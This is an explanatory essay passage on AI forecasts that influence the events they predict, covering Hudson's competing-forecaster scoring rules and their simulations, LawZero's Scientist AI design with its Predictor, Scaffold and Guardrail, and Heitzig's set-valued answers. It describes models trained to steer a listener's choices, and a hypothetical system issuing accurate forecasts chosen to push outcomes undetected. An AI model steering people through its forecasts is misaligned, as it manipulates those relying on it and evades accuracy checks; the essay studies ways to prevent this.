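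The company also needs a rule for choosing when the forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main version, it believes the more favourable forecast for each option and then takes the option that looks best. Hudson (2024), in the preprint of *Joint Scoring Rules*, calls this rule "optimistic". It leaves the forecasters with four main ways to mislead the company:

- One forecaster says that A has a 20% chance. The company still believes the rival's 50% and chooses A, and the dishonest forecaster loses 0.223 on average.
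- Both say that A has a 20% chance. The company chooses B and both earn zero, but either of them could gain 0.223 by telling the truth about A and getting it chosen.
- One says that B has a 60% chance. The company chooses B, and the dishonest forecaster loses 0.253.
- Both say that B has a 60% chance. The company chooses B, but either of them could tell the truth about B without changing that choice, and gain 0.253.

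Hudson's theorem extends this reasoning to any number of options and outcomes. In every *equilibrium*, where no forecaster can gain by changing only its own report, the listener takes the best option and has honest forecasts for it. Othman and Sandholm's impossibility result doesn't apply here because it covers a single adviser. The payment rule also doesn't require the listener to put a value on the outcomes. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scoring rules, only zero-sum ones of this form can guarantee both the best choice and honest forecasts for it, so developers are unlikely to create this incentive for honesty by accident.

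Forecasts for options the listener doesn't take are less reliable. If both forecasters are honest about A, they could report anything from about 8% to 50% for B in equilibrium. If one reported less than 8%, the other could gain by exaggerating B's chance to just over 50%, so that the company chose B and exposed the first forecaster's larger error. If the company wants an accurate figure for B too, it can sometimes choose B at random. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this doesn't require the company to risk choosing an option it finds unacceptable, so the mayor would never have to keep a town at home as a test.

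A listener may find the optimistic rule hard to follow. A company that hears 20% from one forecaster and 50% from the other has to ignore the 20%. Hudson shows that averaging the forecasts also works if there are two forecasters and the listener's preferences meet a standard rationality condition. With three or more, all of them might understate the best option, and if one reported honestly instead, that might not raise the average enough to get the option chosen.

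Hudson tested the idea in a simulation with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities. The simulated listener had randomly generated preferences and was more likely to choose actions that looked better by those preferences. Hudson trained models to forecast the outcomes. The training took into account how each forecast changed the listener's choice, so it directly rewarded models for steering that choice.

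One model had no rival, another competed with an exact copy of itself, and a third competed with a slightly different version, which Hudson made by randomly switching off parts of the network. The model without a rival became the most accurate about the actions the listener took. But its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the listener's results stopped improving. With either kind of rival, accuracy across all the actions increased and the listener's results kept improving. Without a rival, steering reinforced itself, because the worse a forecast was, the more the model gained by keeping the listener from testing it.

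In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competing with an exact copy reduced a model's steering about as much as removing the reward for it, which is similar to training on historical records. Competing with a slightly different version reduced steering faster and further than removing the reward did. The results changed little when Hudson used the Brier score, averaged the forecasts or added more forecasters.

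These experiments support the idea that competition removes the reward for steering, but they don't test the main theorem closely. The simulated listener chose partly at random, as in quantal response, while the theorem is about a listener who always takes the option that looks best. The environment was also tiny compared with the decisions people would want a powerful AI adviser for.

The theorem also assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If one knows more than another, it can gain by misleading the company into choosing the worse project. Suppose two forecasters know that project A has a 50% chance of success. One also knows that project B has a 25% chance, but its rival sincerely believes that B's chance is 5%. If the better-informed forecaster is honest, the company chooses A and both earn zero. If it says that B has a 51% chance, the company chooses B and the forecaster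 gains 0.084 on average, because the logarithmic score penalizes a forecast of 51% less than one of 5% when the true chance is 25%.

Hudson suspects that something similar helped in the experiments, where slight differences between the two versions gave the more accurate one an incentive to get a neglected action chosen. During training, trying neglected actions exposes bad forecasts, so the models can improve. But when a mayor has only one decision to make, the same incentive could lead the town to choose the wrong action.

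Hudson is less concerned about unequal knowledge when both forecasters are versions of the same model, and the slightly different versions in the experiments didn't become dishonest. But two versions of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. If both wrongly predict that evacuating is more dangerous than staying, they will agree, score zero, and honestly advise the mayor to keep everyone at home.

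## Scientist AI and answers that allow for their own effect

Competition between forecasters cancels out the reward for influencing a listener. The Scientist AI design is meant never to create that reward, because it excludes from the forecaster's training whatever happens after people read a forecast. But its forecasts must still be correct after people read them.

LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, is developing Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains the worry behind the project, that AI systems trained to imitate people and optimize for outcomes can quietly become goal-directed.

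### A predictor and a scaffold

Bengio and colleagues divide the system into two parts. The *Predictor* is a neural network that estimates how likely a statement is to be true in a given context. The *Scaffold* is an ordinary program that queries the Predictor and controls what the system releases. People can read and audit the Scaffold's rules much more easily than the inside of a neural network.

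The Predictor learns from a fixed set of records. Most of them state who said what and when, so "the founder said her product works" counts as evidence about the founder, not as a fact about the product. Training moves the Predictor toward the probabilities that follow from these records and a broad set of starting assumptions. Developers may not reward, rank or select versions of the Predictor by the consequences of their answers. For example, they can't keep the version whose published forecasts turned out most accurate, because those forecasts might have come true by influencing what people did. Developers can add the outcomes to the records for a later version, but only as ordinary evidence.

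The Predictor can still forecast its own influence, because the Scaffold can ask it what would follow each number it might release. For the gradual mayor, the Predictor should answer:

| If the Scaffold released | Chance of heavy casualties |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.362 |
| 0.20 | 0.324 |
| 0.29 | 0.290 |
| 0.40 | 0.248 |

The Scaffold looks for a row in which the two numbers match, and releases 0.29. In slightly simplified notation, it needs a number q such that

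q = Q(y | x, do(release q)),

where y is the event, x is the context and Q is the Predictor's estimate. The "do" marks an intervention. Without it, a hypothetical answer of 0.10 would count as evidence of a weak storm, because low forecasts usually come before weak storms.

Unlike the adviser rewarded by the Brier score, the Predictor has no incentive to move the number away from 0.29. Each hypothetical question has one right answer, and nothing in training depends on which number the Scaffold releases.

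An earlier paper from the group, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), proposed that the Scientist AI could avoid the problem by making predictions about an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or doesn't affect anything else. (Heitzig objects that such answers describe the wrong world, and traces the idea to *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), but that paper is about estimating the risk of harm from an AI agent's actions.) In the imagined world, the mayor's risk is 0.40, as it was for the counterfactual oracle, and the question always has a single answer. Under the 2026 design, the question is about the mayor's actual world, but it can have several answers or none.

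### When no answer fits

No number satisfies the constraint for the jumpy mayor, who evacuates the town on hearing 0.10 or more. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the Scaffold can then release the number that comes closest to satisfying it. If it releases 0.10, the town evacuates and the true chance is 0.02, a gap of 0.08. For any lower number, the town stays and the gap is more than 0.30, so the Scaffold releases 0.10.

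That result is partly luck. Suppose the mayor evacuates the town only if the number is 0.30 or higher. Releasing 0.30 leaves a gap of 0.28, but if the Scaffold releases 0.299, people stay home and the gap is only 0.101. The Scaffold would therefore release 0.299, and the town would face a 40% risk. For any threshold above 0.21, the number with the smallest gap is one that keeps people at home.

The design also includes a *Guardrail*, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the chance of some specified harm too much compared with saying nothing. It wouldn't help in the hurricane case, because the town also stays at home if it hears nothing. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that they assume silence is the cautious choice, and that situations like this one, where silence is risky, need a separate analysis. The Scaffold would do better to query the Predictor about each action and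 give the mayor both risks.

### Why the choice among several answers matters

For the startup founder, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 all satisfy the constraint exactly, so looking for the smallest gap doesn't separate them.

Bengio and colleagues give a simple example of what could go wrong if the Predictor made such choices itself. A number moves one step up or down in each round. If the system announces a chance of moving up anywhere between 25% and 75%, that becomes the true chance, so every announcement in this range is correct. A system could announce 75% whenever the number is below 100 and 25% whenever it is above. Starting from zero, the number would then reach 100 in about 200 rounds on average. Nobody could detect this steering by checking the system's accuracy, because every forecast would be correct.

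The paper's formal version of the training rule, *consequence invariance*, is partly a response to this. Roughly, it requires training to treat two possible futures alike if the starting assumptions don't distinguish them. Up and down are mirror images in the example, so if a Predictor with this property pulls the number toward 100 on one side of zero, it has to pull equally hard toward −100 on the other. It therefore can't pull the number to 100 from every starting point, but it could still pull it to zero, which is its own mirror image. A company's success and failure aren't mirror images, so this symmetry would protect the founder much less.

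The main theorem concerns a different danger, that training might accidentally produce a Predictor that hides serious risks. The probability of this is at most R × C, where R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among randomly generated ones with similar overall error, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should be small, because causing a serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, but they concede that nobody can calculate either number directly in practice. Their argument doesn't cover the choice between 0.1 and 0.9, because both answers are correct and the Predictor can give either one without making a mistake.

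### Preferring the less harmful answer

The design therefore leaves the choice to the Scaffold, under explicit rules that people can audit. For example, the paper allows a rule that the Scaffold should choose the answer with the lower predicted probability of harm.

If the designers count the company's collapse as the harm, the Scaffold releases 0.9, because the probability of collapse is then 0.1, compared with 0.9 if it releases 0.1. The forecast of 0.9 is as true as the forecast of 0.1, and it leaves the founder far better off. The same rule would work well for the newspaper with three correct forecasts of a bank run, since almost everyone would want it to print the lowest. Any forecast requires releasing some number, and it is better to choose that number by a written rule than by a preference hidden inside a neural network.

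But the founder asked for a forecast, and the one she gets now depends on what somebody else counts as harm. If her success would ruin a competitor, the competitor's workers might disagree about which forecast is less harmful. The choice is even harder in elections. In the earlier example of the small party, 3% and 6% were both correct forecasts, but only 6% would put the party in parliament. To choose the less harmful one, the Scaffold's designers would have to decide whether the country is better off with the party in parliament, and voters would see only the resulting forecast.

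Bengio and colleagues say that defining harm is a very difficult human value judgement. They don't think the definition has to be perfect, because in their analysis it affects only the Guardrail and the assessment of risk. That seems too relaxed if the Scaffold also uses the definition to choose among forecasts, since the definition then affects which forecast comes true. The Scaffold could publish its reason ("0.9 was the least harmful of three correct answers"), but investors who knew that might react differently to 0.9, and it might no longer be correct.

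The Guardrail can also block some of the candidates. It compares *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something happens to the chance that it doesn't. With no answer, the company has a 0.6 chance of failing, or a log-odds of 0.41. Releasing the answer 0.1 raises the log-odds to 2.20. If the designers allow an increase of at most 1, the Guardrail blocks 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9.

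Limiting the effect of each answer doesn't limit the combined effect of many answers. Suppose the Guardrail lets each forecast raise the log-odds of some disaster by at most 0.1, and each of 100 forecasts raises them by 0.09. If the effects add up, a 1% risk rises to about 99%, although the Guardrail approves every forecast. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat safety over the whole period of use as a separate condition, which developers have to check or assume.

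A few months before that paper, Fornasiere and colleagues had suggested a tie-break that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits the least about the future. If that means the number nearest to 50%, the founder would hear 0.8. This is the least stable of the three answers, because if her investors took it as 0.79, the true chance would be slightly lower still, and each further correction would move the answer down toward 0.1. A rule that ignores consequences keeps the designers' preferences about startups out of the answer, but the company's future still depends on the rule.

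### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig would rather remove the choice by having the oracle report a set of probabilities instead of a single one. It is less obvious when a set is correct. It isn't enough to require that the true chance, once people have heard the set, lies somewhere inside it, because "between 0 and 1" always passes that test. The single answers 0.1 and 0.9 also pass, and neither contains the other, so the oracle would still have to choose.

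Heitzig therefore asks for more. People who hear "0.10 to 0.40" may settle on part of it, such as 0.30, and act on that. A set is *strongly self-consistent* if it contains exactly the chances that could result from people adopting some part of it. If f(C) is the chance of success after people adopt the set C, then

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a part of C }.

So however people narrow the answer down, the resulting chance is still in the set, and every chance in the set would result from some way of narrowing it down. One way is to narrow it to the empty set, which stands for hearing no answer. Every strongly self-consistent set for the founder must therefore contain the baseline of 0.4.

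Listing 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 wouldn't work, because it leaves out the baseline and ignores how people react to the list as a whole. In Heitzig's model, investors respond to the midpoint of the numbers they hear, but a wide spread unsettles them and pulls the company's chance toward 0.4. If they heard all three numbers, the chance would be 0.41, which isn't on the list.

The oracle can build a correct set from nothing:

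1. If people hear no answer, the chance is 0.40, so 0.40 goes in.
2. If they hear 0.40, the chance is 0.31, so 0.31 goes in.
3. They could now adopt 0.31 alone, which gives 0.23, or both numbers, which gives 0.27. Both results go in.

The process continues, and the set only ever grows. Any strongly self-consistent set has to contain all these numbers, so there is one smallest such set, which Heitzig calls the *least fixed point*. It is the answer he wants the oracle to report. If the forecast has no effect on the event, it is a single number, the ordinary forecast. (When the process never ends, the oracle also has to include the values that the numbers approach.)

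Heitzig proves that a least fixed point always exists, even if people's reactions jump, whereas the 1954 proofs for single numbers required continuous reactions. For example, the risk is 0.40 if the jumpy mayor hears nothing and 0.02 if the mayor hears 0.40, and no other risk is possible. The set containing just those two numbers is therefore strongly self-consistent, although no single number is correct.

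These are the same two risks as in the option-by-option answer, but without labels. A mayor who hears "0.02 or 0.40" doesn't learn that the difference depends on leaving.

### From the baseline to an equilibrium

For the founder, the smallest set contains every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. Such an answer would be hard to use, so Heitzig also considers oracles that report only intervals.

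He proves a simple result for intervals under two conditions. First, the chance of success must never jump or fall as the announced number rises. Second, announcing a range must lead to a chance within the span of chances that its individual numbers would produce. The answer then runs from the baseline to the self-consistent number that someone would reach by starting at the baseline and repeatedly correcting it.

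The founder's corrections go from 0.40 to 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and on toward 0.10, so her interval is 0.10 to 0.40. Strictly, the theorem doesn't cover her case, because Heitzig's example breaks the second condition. Announcing 0.98 leads to a chance of 94.5% and announcing 1.00 leads to 95.0%, but announcing "0.98 to 1.00" leads to only 94.1%, because the spread unsettles investors. Her interval is still right, because every range inside it leads to a chance that is also inside it.

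The interval leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Heitzig's defense is that someone who starts at 0.40 and keeps correcting will never reach them. But a founder would probably like to know that her company could have a 90% chance if everyone believed in it.

The answer also depends heavily on the baseline, because corrections go down from a baseline below 0.8 and up from one above it. If reactions to single numbers stayed the same and both conditions held, a baseline of 0.79 would give an interval of 0.10 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 would give 0.81 to 0.90. An error of two percentage points in estimating the baseline could therefore change the answer from pessimistic to optimistic.

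### Including every self-consistent answer

Heitzig also offers an *even-handed* version, the smallest strongly self-consistent set that contains the baseline and every self-consistent number. For the founder, this set runs from 0.10 to 0.90. The range no longer depends on which side of 0.8 the baseline is on, but it is much wider.

Heitzig's model also gives the founder's actual chance after each answer:

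| What the founder and her investors hear | Chance of success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.41 |

Heitzig is right that neither interval leaves the oracle a choice. A system that wanted the company to fail couldn't use the rule to make it fail, as long as it estimated people's reactions honestly. But people have to choose the rule, which Heitzig calls "a real modelling decision", and in this example the even-handed version nearly doubles the founder's chance compared with the narrower one. That choice affects her as much as the Scaffold's preference for less harm would, and it is harder for her to see that anyone made a decision about her company.

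The narrower interval also cuts her chance from 0.40 to 0.22, so she would have been better off not asking. A preference for less harm would avoid this.

How useful a range is depends on the decision. An investor who needs at least an even chance of success can decide to stay out after hearing "0.10 to 0.40", but learns almost nothing from "0.10 to 0.90". The investor may also mistake the range for the oracle's uncertainty about the company. There is no such uncertainty in the model, because the chance of success is 0.22 once people hear "0.10 to 0.40" and take it as a whole.

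Heitzig suggests that sets could also help the Guardrail, which could use the highest probability of harm in the set to decide whether to release the answer, withhold it or refer the decision to someone else. In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues tested a similar rule, which blocked an action if any sufficiently plausible theory gave it too high a chance of causing harm. They tested it in a simulated game with ten slot machines, which exploded if a payout was too large. At the most cautious settings, the rule prevented nearly all explosions, but only by blocking almost every move, so the player won very little.

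### Predicting reactions to answers nobody has heard

Neither Bengio and colleagues nor Heitzig reports a working system. Bengio and colleagues list what the processing of records must achieve but don't give a finished method, and they leave how several Predictors would interact to future work. Heitzig calculated his answers for an invented founder. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues said LawZero was building Scientist AI step by step and testing each component at increasing scales.

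Both proposals require a model of how people would react to answers they never hear. If the oracle reports to two decimal places, it has 101 single numbers to consider, or 5,151 intervals, but it can observe the reaction to only one each time. Heitzig lists this as an open question. Bengio and colleagues assume that the same causes will operate in the future as in the past, so the Predictor could learn from how investors responded to human analysts. They also suggest setting up small artificial situations in which a prediction affects the outcome, and adding the results to the training records.

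But people may not treat a powerful AI system as they treat an analyst, and their reactions will change if they come to rely on it more. If the gradual mayor began to react 50% more strongly to each forecast, releasing a forecast of 0.29 would make the true risk 0.23.

The founder's case is far more sensitive to the Predictor's errors. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the true chance of success is less than half a percentage point above the announced one. If the Predictor underestimated her chance by one percentage point throughout, neither 0.8 nor 0.9 would appear self-consistent, and the Scaffold would find only one answer that did, about 0.08. A preference for less harm couldn't help, because the Scaffold would have no other answer to choose. Unless the Guardrail withheld the answer, the Scaffold would release 0.08 and the company would very probably fail, which would make the forecast look accurate.
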